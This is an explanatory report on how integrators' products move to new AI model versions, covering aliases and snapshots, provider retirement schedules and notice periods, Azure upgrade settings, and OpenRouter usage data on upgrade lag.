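# How fast products built on AI models move to new model versions

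## How a product comes to run a particular model version

Many products with an AI feature don't have their own AI model. When a customer types a question into a travel site's chat window, the site's software usually sends it over the internet to a language model that another company trained and runs, then shows the reply. The company behind the travel site is an *integrator*, meaning a company or developer whose product sends requests to a model that someone else runs. The company that trained the model is the provider. The best-known providers are OpenAI (the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). An integrator can reach a model through the provider's own application programming interface (API), which accepts requests from other companies' software, or through a cloud platform such as Microsoft Foundry or Amazon Bedrock, which offers models from several providers.

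Providers release new versions often. OpenAI's *Changelog* records GPT-5 in August 2025, GPT-5.1 in November, GPT-5.2 in December, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 between March and July 2026, the first GPT-6 model in September and GPT-6.2 in November. Providers later retire old versions, so every integrator eventually has to move. An integrator that moves early gives its users a version few people have tried, but waiting leaves them with any faults in the old one.

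### From the click to the version that answers

When a customer of the travel site sends a question, the site's software puts it in a request along with the site's own instructions and the name of a model, such as `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23`. In the simplest case, that name is written in the source code or a settings file, and only the integrator's developers can change it.

In larger products, more people help decide which model runs. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is an unusually well-documented example. According to Anthropic's *Model configuration*, a user can set the model during a session, at launch, through an environment variable (a value that the operating system passes to the program) or in a settings file. An administrator can set a default for the whole organisation and restrict which models are available. If another company embeds Claude Code in its own platform, that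 company's model configuration overrides the administrator's, but the administrator's list of permitted models still applies unless the company supplies its own list.

Program updates also affect which model a user can run. Sonnet 5.5 requires Claude Code 2.1.284 or later, so a user who never updates cannot reach it. An update can also move users to a newer model. For users who connected directly to Anthropic's API and had `claude-fable-5` saved in their user settings, version 2.1.257 replaced that value with `fable`, which now leads to Fable 5.1.

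The request may then pass through a gateway, a server that a company places between its applications and the providers, typically to control access and cost. Whoever runs the gateway decides which versions it will serve. Anthropic warns that a gateway without a configuration for Fable 5.1 rejects requests for that model. Services for building applications add a similar layer. Replit, one such service, supplies ready-made connections to models. In *Which version of GPT-40 is used in Replit's AI integrations?*, a builder planning a project around the GPT-4o connection asked on Replit's forum whether Replit had set it to a fixed version or to a name that might soon stop working.

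On a cloud platform, the code may not contain a model name. Customers of Microsoft Foundry create a "deployment", a named entry in their account, and their code calls the deployment. Microsoft ties the model version and an upgrade setting to that entry, so the version can change without any change to the code. To find out which version is running, a customer has to look in the portal or query the platform. The same short name can also refer to different models on different platforms. In Claude Code, `sonnet` means Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's own API, Sonnet 4.6 on Claude Platform on AWS, and Sonnet 4.5 on Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry.

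In the last step, the provider's software looks up the model name and passes the request to a version of that model. A different model can still answer, because some models run behind safety classifiers, which are filters that screen requests for dangerous content. For example, if a classifier flags a biology question to Fable 5.1, Claude Code can move the session to Opus 5.

### Fixed names and moving names

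A *snapshot* is a model version with a fixed, usually dated, name that the provider promises not to retrain or replace. An *alias* is a model name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot without the integrator changing any code. *Pinning* means naming a snapshot in the code, so the version changes only when the integrator changes it or the provider switches it off. OpenAI's reference page *GPT-5.5* lists `gpt-5.5` as the alias and `gpt-5.5-2026-04-23` as the snapshot it points to.

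On 15 December 2025 OpenAI released a new snapshot of its small voice model, `gpt-realtime-mini`. On 13 January 2026, 29 days later, it pointed the model's alias to that snapshot. Integrators who used the alias in their code moved to the new version that day without doing anything, while those who had pinned the October snapshot stayed on it. Anyone who disliked the new version could go back by naming the old one.

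Aliases differ in which models they can point to. Google's `gemini-flash-latest` moves to every new release in its line, including preview and experimental models, with two weeks' notice by email. Google also has an alias on its cloud platform that always points to the latest stable model. Other aliases are defined by purpose. OpenAI's *Models* catalogue lists Daybreak Blue as an alias for "frontier general-purpose models" with safeguards for defensive cybersecurity, so it can move from one model family to another. The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gave a week as the typical delay before an alias moved to a new snapshot, and recommended specific versions for production use.

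It is hard to tell from a model's name whether it always refers to the same version. Anthropic dropped dates from its snapshot names with the 4.6 generation, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot even though it looks like `claude-sonnet-4-5`, which is an alias. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* calls the belief that the newer names can move to a different version "a common misconception". Anyone who searches source code for dates to separate pinned names from floating ones will misclassify the newer Claude models. OpenAI's recent practice is less clear, since the only entry under "Snapshots" in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is the dateless `gpt-6-astra`.

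Pinning also requires the provider to publish a fixed version. In *Feature Request*, a developer on OpenAI's forum asked for a dated snapshot of the GPT-5 chat model, arguing that published research needs a model whose behaviour will not change afterwards. A similar alias, `chat-latest`, moved to a new version on 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and OpenAI recommends other models for production.

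A snapshot fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but not everything around them. Anthropic cautions that changes to the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic (the step that picks each next word) occasionally cause small differences in behaviour under an unchanged name. The differences are sometimes larger. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026 and three days later fixed a bug in image encoding that had degraded their understanding of pictures. Integrators got the fix under the same model names, without having to upgrade, and OpenAI advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

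### How a version ends

*Deprecation* is the provider's announcement that it will switch a version off. *Retirement*, or shutdown, is the date from which the version is no longer available, and the *notice period* is the time between the two. A *late migration* is one that an integrator makes after the retirement date, and the product's requests to the old version fail from that date until the migration.

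These definitions follow OpenAI's usage, in which a deprecated model still works but has an announced end. Microsoft calls a version "deprecated" when it is closed to new customers but still available to existing ones. Microsoft sets a model's retirement date at launch, so closing the model to new customers is a separate event from announcing its end. However, in the status field that software reads from Microsoft's platform, "deprecated" means that a version has stopped working.

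| Condition of the version | OpenAI's term | Microsoft's documentation | Microsoft's status field |
|---|---|---|---|
| In normal service | Active | Generally Available | GenerallyAvailable |
| Still answers, on its way out | Deprecated | Deprecated | Deprecating |
| No longer answers | Shutdown | Retired | Deprecated |

Microsoft uses "deprecation" in yet another sense for models that customers run on managed computing capacity. After deprecation, neither new nor existing customers can create a new deployment. "Deprecation dates" on different platforms can therefore easily refer to different events.

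A model version's retirement date depends on the host as well as the model. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft retired the GPT-4o snapshot dated 6 August 2024. The same snapshot is available on OpenAI's own API until 14 January 2027, about nine and a half months longer.

### Three ways in which a version changes

The integrator can choose to move to a new model version. Its developers either change the model name in the code or create a new deployment and shift traffic to it, ideally after testing.

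The platform can also move a product to a new version on its own schedule, through either an alias or an *automatic upgrade*, a setting that lets the platform move a customer's deployment to a newer version. Microsoft lets customers with Standard deployments choose to be upgraded as soon as a new default version appears, to wait until the current version expires, or to opt out of automatic upgrades.

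The retirement of a model version can also force the change. If a customer opted out of automatic upgrades and did nothing else, the deployment starts returning errors on the retirement date, and the product won't work again until someone moves it to another version.

The setting that waits for expiry falls between the last two cases, because the retirement fixes the date and the platform makes the change. For example, Microsoft upgraded Standard deployments of the August 2024 GPT-4o snapshot to GPT-5.1 when the snapshot retired. Such a move is best counted as an automatic upgrade, because nobody at the integrator had to act, even though the retirement set the date. The cause of a move matters when interpreting any figure on speed. A burst of changes in the week before a shutdown is weak evidence that integrators liked the new version, and the sudden move of an alias is no evidence of what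 they thought of it.

### Counting the lag

*Upgrade lag* is the time between the release of a newer version and when an integrator's product starts running it. There are at least three ways to combine the lags of individual products into a figure for a whole market, and they can give very different results.

In a hypothetical market of 100 integrators, five send 80% of all requests and upgrade in the first week. The other 95 send the remaining 20% and stay on the old version. After that week, 80% of traffic and 5% of customers have moved to the new version. If each of the five large integrators runs four applications and each of the others runs one, then 20 of 115 applications have moved, or about 17%.

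The average lag also depends on whether it is weighted by traffic or by customer. If the 95 wait a full year, until a retirement forces them to move, and the five move after one week, the mean lag is about 11 weeks weighted by traffic (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 52) and about 49 weeks weighted by customer (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 52). The medians are one week and 52 weeks, respectively. In this market, most use would move within a week even though most companies would wait a year.

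Traffic is usually the closest guide to how many people meet a flaw, though it counts requests rather than people, and one careless answer from a small medical product may do more harm than thousands from a game. Counts of customers and applications are better for studying how integrators behave, partly because traffic can shift without anyone upgrading. If a new integrator joins the invented market, starts on the new version and sends as many requests as all the others together, the new version's share of traffic rises from 80% to 90% even though none of the 95 has upgraded.

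Skipped versions also complicate the measurement of lag for a single product, because a product can run an outdated version for a long time and still have a short lag on the version it adopts next. OpenAI shuts down GPT-5 on its API on 11 December 2026 and recommends GPT-6.1 Sol as the replacement. An integrator that stays on GPT-5 until that day and then switches to GPT-6.1 Sol adopts a version that is 73 days old, so its lag by the definition above is 73 days. But GPT-5's first successor, GPT-5.1, came out 393 days before the shutdown, and the integrator will have skipped at least five releases.

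### Two durations

The central question is whether upgrade lag is longer than *discovery time*, the time between a version's release and the first credible report of a given flaw in it. If it is, the integrator has a chance to read about the flaw before deciding whether to upgrade. Otherwise, the product is already running the new version when the flaw is reported.

The image bug in GPT-6 Sol is a small example, with a discovery time of at most three days. A product that adopted the model on release day had the bug until it was fixed, while one that waited a week avoided it. But the second product spent that week on an older model with its own flaws, some of which the new model may have fixed. Adopting a new version quickly can therefore help or harm users. Their *exposure* to flaws is the share of use that runs on a flawed version, added up over time. If half of all use runs on a flawed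 version for ten days, exposure is five share-days.

No single kind of evidence covers both durations. Provider documents give the release and shutdown dates between which an integrator can move, but not when it did. Usage records can show how fast traffic shifts, but seldom who shifted it or why. Code repositories record the day a developer changed a model name, but they miss private code and any change made behind an alias. Tests of an old version against a new one can show what the move would break, which can help explain why an integrator waits. Incident reports give discovery times, but only for flaws that somebody made public.

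## What the providers' rules allow and when they force a change

A product can run a model version only between the version's release and retirement, and the provider sets both dates. Between those dates, the version a product runs depends on the model name in the integrator's code and, on some cloud platforms, on a setting in the customer's account.

### Names that end with their snapshot

Most of OpenAI's short model names belong to a single generation. For example, `gpt-5` points to the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, and OpenAI lists both for shutdown on 11 December 2026. Requests for `gpt-5` will then fail, because OpenAI does not reroute them, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). Products that use the name will therefore not move to a GPT-6 model automatically.

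In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed the GPT-5 snapshots only by their dated names, which left it unclear whether the short names would also stop working. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a company that used `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` for high-volume classification asked whether `gpt-5-mini` would keep working after the shutdown, and whether switching to it was a safe way to migrate. Another user, not OpenAI, answered that the short name only points to the dated model. By November, OpenAI had added the short names to the list, so switching to `gpt-5-mini` would not have avoided the shutdown.

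OpenAI also scheduled the older aliases `gpt-4`, `gpt-4-turbo`, `o1`, `o3-mini` and `o4-mini` to end in October 2026, along with the snapshots they point to. In *Deprecation notice*, another forum thread, a developer listed 19 aliases that seemed to have no new model to point to.

An alias may stay on an older snapshot even after a newer one in the same generation is released. The same developer's table from July 2026 shows `gpt-4o` pointing to the August 2024 snapshot, although OpenAI had released a newer GPT-4o snapshot in November 2024. If the table is right, an integrator who used `gpt-4o` to get the newest GPT-4o was still on the older snapshot about 20 months after the newer one came out.

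The list for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is also less explicit than the one for GPT-5. It names the models and their dated snapshots but not the short names that software sends, such as `gpt-4o-mini`. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026), a guide for website owners, points out that most plugins use those short names. It advises readers to assume that these names will stop working on the same day.

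### Names that move to the next generation

Neither the name nor the definition of OpenAI's `chat-latest` alias limits it to one model generation. OpenAI introduced it on 28 May 2026 as a pointer to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT and first moved it 27 days later. The next two moves came after 43 and 62 days. By October, the kind of model it tracked had also changed, and OpenAI described it as pointing to the latest model available to paying ChatGPT subscribers.

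However, a name that contains "latest" may not move to a newer generation. `chatgpt-4o-latest` and the `chat-latest` names for GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 all included a generation, and OpenAI scheduled each of them for shutdown in 2026 instead of pointing it at a newer one. When `chatgpt-4o-latest` ended on 17 February, the recommended replacement was `gpt-5.1-chat-latest`. An integrator who switched to it that day had to migrate again within 156 days, because it ended on 23 July.

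Google's `gemini-flash-latest` is a moving name of the same kind, but Google can also move a product to a newer generation when its code uses a fixed name. According to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026), Google planned to route requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` and `gemini-2.5-flash` to `gemini-3.8-flash` and `gemini-3.5-flash-lite` from 1 December 2026. The integrator's code keeps working, but answers, speed and cost all change. A product built on the Pro model also moves to a different class of model, because both replacements are from Google's Flash line.

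Each of Anthropic's newer model names refers to a fixed snapshot and can't be switched to a newer version, and requests to a retired Claude model fail. Models from other companies on Microsoft Foundry often work in a similar way. Microsoft says a new version of such a model may have a new identifier, as with Meta's `Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct` and `Meta-Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct`, both of which it retired in favour of `Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct`. Customers may also have to change the API version their code uses.

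A model name's wording is therefore a poor guide to how far a product using that name can move to newer versions. `gpt-5` ends with one snapshot even though it looks general, and `gemini-2.5-pro`, which looks specific, leads to a different generation after its retirement.

### Azure's three upgrade settings

Azure is the Microsoft cloud that hosts Foundry. Microsoft's *Working with models* gives the values that software uses for its three upgrade settings.

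| Setting | Value in the API | When the version changes | What happens at retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade to the new default | `OnceNewDefaultVersionAvailable` | Within two weeks of a change of default version | The deployment moves to the current default |
| Upgrade when expired | `OnceCurrentVersionExpired` | At retirement, unless the customer changes it sooner | The deployment moves to the current default |
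| No automatic upgrade | `NoAutoUpgrade` | Only when the customer changes it | The deployment stops working |

The default is the version that Microsoft designates as standard for a model. Microsoft notifies customers at least two weeks before it designates a new default, then upgrades deployments on the first setting within two weeks. With the minimum notice, a customer on that setting has two to four weeks from the announcement to test the new version. These periods do not limit the upgrade lag, which is measured from the version's release, because Microsoft also decides how long after release a version becomes the default.

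Customers can try a new version in a separate deployment as soon as Microsoft releases it. They can also return to the previous major version until its retirement date. If a region does not yet have the new version, Microsoft's engineers install it there as part of the scheduled upgrade, without delaying the upgrade.

Microsoft says that Azure treats a deployment whose upgrade setting is empty, or `null`, as "upgrade when expired", but does not say which option the portal's drop-down menu shows first. On OpenAI's own API, a neglected pin to a snapshot leads to errors when the snapshot is retired. A neglected Azure deployment with an empty setting keeps working, but with another model, possibly from a later generation, as when Microsoft moved deployments from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1. The product avoids an outage, but its users may get answers from a model that the integrator has never tested.

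Microsoft recommends automatic upgrades to the default version for customers in the early stages of testing. It suggests that customers who have already built a model into an application may want to choose a specific version and test the next one before moving to it.

The three settings apply only to Standard deployments. Azure also sells provisioned deployments, in which a customer reserves a fixed amount of processing capacity. Microsoft handles these separately to give customers "the greatest control over when and how" they migrate. The customer can choose between two methods:

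- In an in-place migration, the deployment keeps its name and size while Azure shifts the traffic to the new version over 20 to 30 minutes. The deployment continues to answer requests throughout.
- In a multi-deployment migration, the customer creates a second provisioned deployment, moves the traffic across at its own pace, checks that no requests have reached the old deployment for five to ten minutes, and then deletes it.

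The second method lets customers switch gradually but requires enough quota to run both deployments at once. Both methods depend on Azure having capacity for the new model, which customers have to check beforehand. A customer with a large provisioned deployment may therefore move later than it would like for reasons unrelated to the model's quality.

Provisioned deployments also make it harder to count automatic upgrades from account settings. Automatic updates work only on Standard deployments, but Microsoft's sample output for a provisioned deployment still includes the value `OnceCurrentVersionExpired`. A count of that value across accounts would have to exclude provisioned deployments.

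### How much notice providers give

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months' for specialised variants, such as its chat, Codex (programming) and deep research models. Preview models may get much less, such as two weeks. OpenAI can shorten all of these periods if safety or compliance requires it.

The minimum notice period for a type of model can change while the model is in use. In August 2026, the three-month category in OpenAI's *Deprecations* covered only specialised variants, but by November it also included image generation models. OpenAI gave 182 days' notice for `gpt-image-1.5` on 2 June, but only 92 days for `gpt-image-2` on 10 November. An integrator who chose `gpt-image-2` in the summer could reasonably have expected six months' notice.

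In other cases OpenAI has given more notice than it promised. It gave 182 days' notice for `gpt-5.3-codex`, a specialised variant, and 88 days' for the preview model `gpt-5.5-cyber-preview`.

When OpenAI plans to shut down a model, it emails customers who are actively using it and publishes the shutdown date in its documentation. Software can also read the date from an optional `shutdown_date` field in the API's list of models. Microsoft sends retirement notices through Service Health alerts and by email to a subscription's owners and contributors. In a large company, these emails may go to someone who doesn't maintain the code.

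A retirement notice gives an integrator a date to plan for, but the provider can change the recommended replacement before then. OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT-5 on 11 June 2026. A forum user quoted OpenAI's list with GPT-5.5 as the replacement. The replacement was GPT-5.6 Sol in the August edition, GPT-6.1 Sol in the November edition and, according to TecAdmin, GPT-6.2 Sol by 1 December. A team that started testing the recommended model in June would have been three recommendations behind by December. Starting later would have avoided that wasted work but left less time to find problems.

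According to TecAdmin, every retirement date on Google's list is the earliest possible one, so a model may last longer. Anthropic's list in November 2026 similarly gave "not sooner than" dates between late November 2026 and February 2027 for Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Integrators can use these dates to see how long a version will be available at least, even before its retirement is announced. OpenAI publishes no such dates for its active models, so an integrator using one knows only that, under the published policy, retirement is at least one notice period away.

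### The October 2026 notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down the remaining snapshots of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027, giving 92 days' notice. Six months' notice would have kept them available until 14 April.

The entry gives no reason for the shorter period, as Digital Matters noted within a week, and OpenAI's policy offers no obvious one. The entry does not mention safety or compliance, and none of the examples of specialised variants resembles GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. Thirteen days earlier, on 1 October, OpenAI had announced the retirement of GPT-5.1 with 182 days' notice. On a plain reading, the policy required about three more months' notice for the four older models.

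OpenAI has given reasons for other retirements. It described the models it deprecated in September 2025 as having "declining usage". In April 2026 it said it wanted to improve reliability and make it easier for developers to choose a model. When it announced that GPT-5.6 would leave ChatGPT, it said that retiring models two generations back "frees up compute" for newer ones, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). Any of these reasons could explain why OpenAI wanted to retire GPT-4o, but none would explain why it could not wait until April.

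Developers' objections to the short notice drew little response on OpenAI's forum. In one thread's title, a developer complained that the shutdown came "without required notice", but the thread had about 200 views and no replies by mid-November. A second thread, in which a developer asked OpenAI to keep GPT-4.1 until a model that behaves the same way exists, had eight replies. The April announcement, which covered far more models, had drawn a stronger reaction in *Deprecation notice*. One developer there called OpenAI's stated reason "simply not a good enough reason", and another threatened to move to Mistral or to open models. The fine-tuned models in that batch had six months' notice, and a developer still urged OpenAI to keep them, so longer notice does not prevent complaints from people who want to keep the model itself.

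The January shutdown is hardest on integrators with fine-tuned models, which a customer has trained further on its own examples. Fine-tuned versions end on the same day as the model underneath, so a customer would normally repeat the training on a newer model. But OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations on 7 May 2026, and on 2 July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. It will stop all new training jobs on 6 January 2027, eight days before the shutdown. According to Digital Matters, these customers have no OpenAI model left to retrain on. They have to get the same behaviour from a general model through instructions, or go to another provider.

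The timing also reduces the useful notice, because the last weeks before 14 January include Christmas and New Year, when many companies avoid changing their software. Data from code repositories could show whether shorter notice leads to more late migrations.

### The 2026 shutdown calendar

OpenAI scheduled model shutdowns on its API for twelve dates in 2026. The table combines the August and November editions of OpenAI's shutdown list, and the notice periods run from announcement to shutdown.

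| Shutdown date in 2026 | Main models affected | Announced | Notice in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 February | `codex-mini-latest` | 17 November 2025 | 87 |
| 17 February | `chatgpt-4o-latest` | 18 November 2025 | 91 |
| 26 March | The first GPT-4 snapshot and GPT-4 previews | 26 September 2025 | 181 |
| 7 May | GPT-4o realtime and audio previews | 15 September 2025 | 234 |
| 12 May | DALL·E 2 and 3 | 14 November 2025 | 179 |
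| 23 July | Older chat, Codex, search and deep research models | 22 April 2026 | 92 |
| 10 August | GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 chat models | 8 May 2026 | 94 |
| 24 September | Sora 2 video models | 24 March 2026 | 184 |
| 28 September | GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct and other early models | 26 September 2025 | 367 |
| 23 October | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, o1, o3-mini and o4-mini | 22 April 2026 | 184 |
| 1 December | Older GPT Image models | 2 June 2026 | 182 |
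| 11 December | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 pro, o3 and o3-pro | 11 June 2026 | 183 |

An integrator that uses one text model would be affected by only one or two of these dates, but one that combines text, speech, images and search could face a migration every few months. A model may also be retired without a recommended replacement, as the entry for OpenAI's Sora video models shows.

The shutdown of 23 October was one of the largest. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) counted seventeen identifiers in advance, including fine-tuned versions. The shutdown appears to have happened on time. Four days later, *Fim de uma era* (Batista, 2026), in the Brazilian magazine BIT, reported that OpenAI had taken the models out of service. In November OpenAI no longer listed them among upcoming shutdowns, and TecAdmin later described o3-mini and o4-mini as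 already shut down. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because BIT and TecAdmin may both rely on OpenAI's published dates, and OpenAI's changelog has no entry for the shutdown.

The shutdown of 11 December was still on schedule on 1 December, when TecAdmin told readers that they had about ten days to switch.

A model may not have shut down on the date OpenAI published. The August edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* records the speech model `gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20` as shut down on 23 July 2026. The November edition lists the same snapshot as deprecated, which in OpenAI's usage means it still works, and gives a shutdown date of 6 January 2027. Either one entry is wrong or OpenAI kept or restored the model. The August edition also gives two shutdown dates for `gpt-4-1106-preview`, 26 March and 23 October, and a developer in *Deprecation notice* said in the spring that it was already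 gone. Anyone who measures late migration by comparing code with OpenAI's list needs to check such cases, because a developer who still used the speech model in August may not have been late.

### Calendars kept by intermediaries

A product that reaches a model through another company's service follows that company's retirement schedule, which can be much shorter than the provider's. GitHub, which hosts software projects, sells a programming assistant called Copilot that offers models from several providers. GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026), published on 7 May, gave customers 25 days' notice that GPT-4.1 would be removed from Copilot. *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026) confirmed the removal on 1 June and suggested GPT-5.5 as a replacement.

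When Copilot dropped GPT-4.1, OpenAI had not announced an end for the model on its API. It did so 135 days later, and the API shutdown comes 227 days after Copilot's removal. Over that period, developers who called GPT-4.1 directly could keep using it, while those who used it through Copilot had to change models. In some companies, an administrator also had to permit the replacement, GPT-5.5, in Copilot's settings before anyone could select it.

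OpenAI follows separate retirement schedules for its own products and its API. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave ChatGPT users 15 days' notice that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would be removed from the app, and said the API would not change for the time being. OpenAI has since scheduled the API versions to shut down 335 days after their removal from ChatGPT. GPT-5.6 will leave ChatGPT on 23 December 2026, 167 days after its API release, but OpenAI's November list gives no end date for it in the API. News that OpenAI is "retiring" a model can therefore alarm integrators whose products are not affected, or lead them to ignore a later notice that does affect them.

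Retirement dates also vary by cloud host. Microsoft retired the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o months before OpenAI will, and TecAdmin notes that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules for Claude models. An integrator using Claude through either platform cannot rely on the date Anthropic publishes for its own API.

Small businesses may not know which calendar applies to them. Digital Matters explains that many website plugins store their choice of model as a setting in the site's database, so a search of the source code will not find it. A shop owner may never have chosen GPT-4o mini, but a plugin set to use it will fail in January unless the owner or the plugin's maker changes the setting.

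### How long a pin can last

The longest a product can stay on one snapshot through a provider's standard API is the time between the snapshot's release and its shutdown. In the table, this period starts on the date in the snapshot's name, which is normally its release date.

| Snapshot | Notice | Shutdown | Days available | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4-turbo-2024-04-09` | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 927 | 30.5 |
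| `gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18` | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 910 | 29.9 |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 891 | 29.3 |
| `o1-2024-12-17` | 22 April 2026 | 23 October 2026 | 675 | 22.2 |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 640 | 21.0 |
| `o3-2025-04-16` | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 604 | 19.8 |
| `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13` | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 504 | 16.6 |
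| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 491 | 16.1 |
| `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` | Not given | 30 November 2026 (tentative) | 427 | 14.0 |
| `gpt-5.4-nano-2026-03-17` | 1 October 2026 | 1 April 2027 | 380 | 12.5 |
| `gpt-realtime-mini-2025-10-06` | 22 April 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 290 | 9.5 |

The last row covers the October snapshot of the small voice model whose alias moved in January 2026. Developers could return to that snapshot for only about six months after the move.

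Lifetimes in the table fall from around 30 months for models released in early and mid-2024 to 12 to 17 months for recent ones, but part of this fall is a selection effect. A model released in late 2025 or 2026 can appear in the table only if its provider has already decided to retire it, so the longer-lived models of that period are missing. For example, GPT-5.2 came out on 11 December 2025 and had no shutdown date on 1 December 2026. Even if OpenAI had announced its retirement that day, six months' notice would have kept it available for nearly 18 months, longer than GPT-5 or GPT-5.1. Lifetimes may really have fallen from about 30 months to below 20, but measuring the change will take another year or two of retirements.

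OpenAI may let a customer buy dedicated capacity to keep a model running after its shutdown date. In the past, it also kept some fine-tuned models running after shutting down their base models. *Deprecation notice* lists the shutdown date for `gpt-3.5-turbo-0613` as September 2024 and the date for its fine-tuned versions as October 2026. OpenAI now shuts down a base model and its fine-tuned versions on the same day.

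For everyone else, the shutdown limits how long a product can trail a newer version. OpenAI released its last GPT-4o snapshot 106 days after the August 2024 one, so a product pinned to the August version can run up to 785 days behind its successor before it stops working. The actual lag may be anywhere from zero to that maximum, because the dates in the table don't show whether integrators moved in the first week or waited until the last day.

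Integrators also don't have to adopt the newest version when an old one is shut down. An integrator that has to give up GPT-5 on 11 December 2026 could choose GPT-5.2, which will be one year old that day and has no announced shutdown date. It would comply with every rule, and its product would still be running a 2025 model well into 2027.

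## Usage records: how fast traffic moves to a new model

The providers' rules let an integrator move to a new version on release day or wait a year or more until the old one shuts down. Platforms that pass requests from integrators to models record how much work each model handles every day, and those records can show when the traffic moved. The most detailed analysis of them is *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which uses data from two platforms with very different customers.

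### Two platforms and their customers

OpenRouter is a marketplace that offers hundreds of models through one API, so a developer can usually switch models by changing the model name in the request. Its website shows how many tokens each model handles per day. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, and providers charge by the token. The economists collected these figures from the live site and the Internet Archive. Their daily series is complete from January 2025. OpenRouter handled over 100 trillion tokens that year.

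The Azure data are Microsoft's own records of how much each customer firm used each model on each day between July 2023 and June 2025. The records cover selected customers and a limited range of models, mostly OpenAI's, but they show each firm's usage separately, while OpenRouter's public figures mostly give totals. Two of the paper's four authors work at Microsoft and one at Amazon.

OpenRouter's customers are mainly app developers, many of them at young companies, and programming makes up nearly half of its recent traffic. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) lists the ten public apps that used the most tokens in a week of April 2025. Cline and Roo Code, two programming assistants that let the programmer choose the model, accounted for 79% of the ten apps' total. Some of the apparent upgrading on OpenRouter is therefore individual programmers picking a new model from a menu, which takes seconds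 and affects only their own work. A company that changes the model behind a customer service chatbot has more to check first. Upgrading on OpenRouter is therefore probably close to the fastest of any large group of users.

### Six releases on OpenRouter

To see how a release affects older models, Demirer and colleagues plotted daily token use from 20 days before to 20 days after each of six launches in 2025. They compared each new model with the five most popular models at the time. Economists call this method an interrupted time series. If use of an older model breaks from its earlier trend on launch day, the launch is the likely cause.

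A better test would give a random group of users access to the new model and withhold it from everyone else. Without such an experiment, the economists have to assume that nothing else disturbed the market when the model launched. A large developer joining OpenRouter in launch week would break that assumption. They also have to assume that the launch did not force users off a deprecated model.

The table combines the six case studies with Fradkin's earlier comparison for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

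| New model | How its use grew | Use of older models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Rose at once | Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly the same amount |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | Rose at once | Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell by a similar amount but kept substantial use |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rose quickly | No visible fall, even for Gemini 1.5 Flash |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grew without a visible effect on rivals | Few visible falls, if any |
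| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rose over time | DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet levelled off, with no sudden break |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Took a very large share within a week | No change in trend |

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025. Use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet immediately dropped by nearly as much as use of 3.7 rose, while use of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. For the traffic that moved, the upgrade lag was days or a few weeks. Fradkin, who studied three of the six releases, found that use of a new model jumps and then settles within a few weeks, although slower growth can continue after that. Integrators who switched this fast could have read about a flaw in Claude 3.7 before adopting it only if someone had found and reported the flaw within those first days or weeks.

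Claude 4 Sonnet drew its early traffic from 3.7 in the same way, but many developers kept using 3.7. Demirer and colleagues infer that the two models differ in ways benchmarks don't capture, giving some developers good reason to prefer the older one. That may be right, but 20 days is too short to distinguish people who prefer the old version from those who haven't got round to switching.

A new model's popularity does not necessarily mean that users of older models have upgraded. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the successor to Gemini 1.5 Flash, soon handled more tokens than any of the models Fradkin compared it with. Yet use of 1.5 Flash did not fall when 2.0 Flash arrived, so the new traffic must have come largely from new applications or from existing customers who sent more requests than before.

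xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, released in late August 2025, grew fastest of all, with help from low prices and partnerships with programming tools. Roo Code offered it free. Claude 4 Sonnet, perhaps the leading programming model at the time, continued on its previous trend.

The release date is less clear-cut for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had released a free experimental version with usage limits about ten days before the full launch. The charts show no sudden shift at either date.

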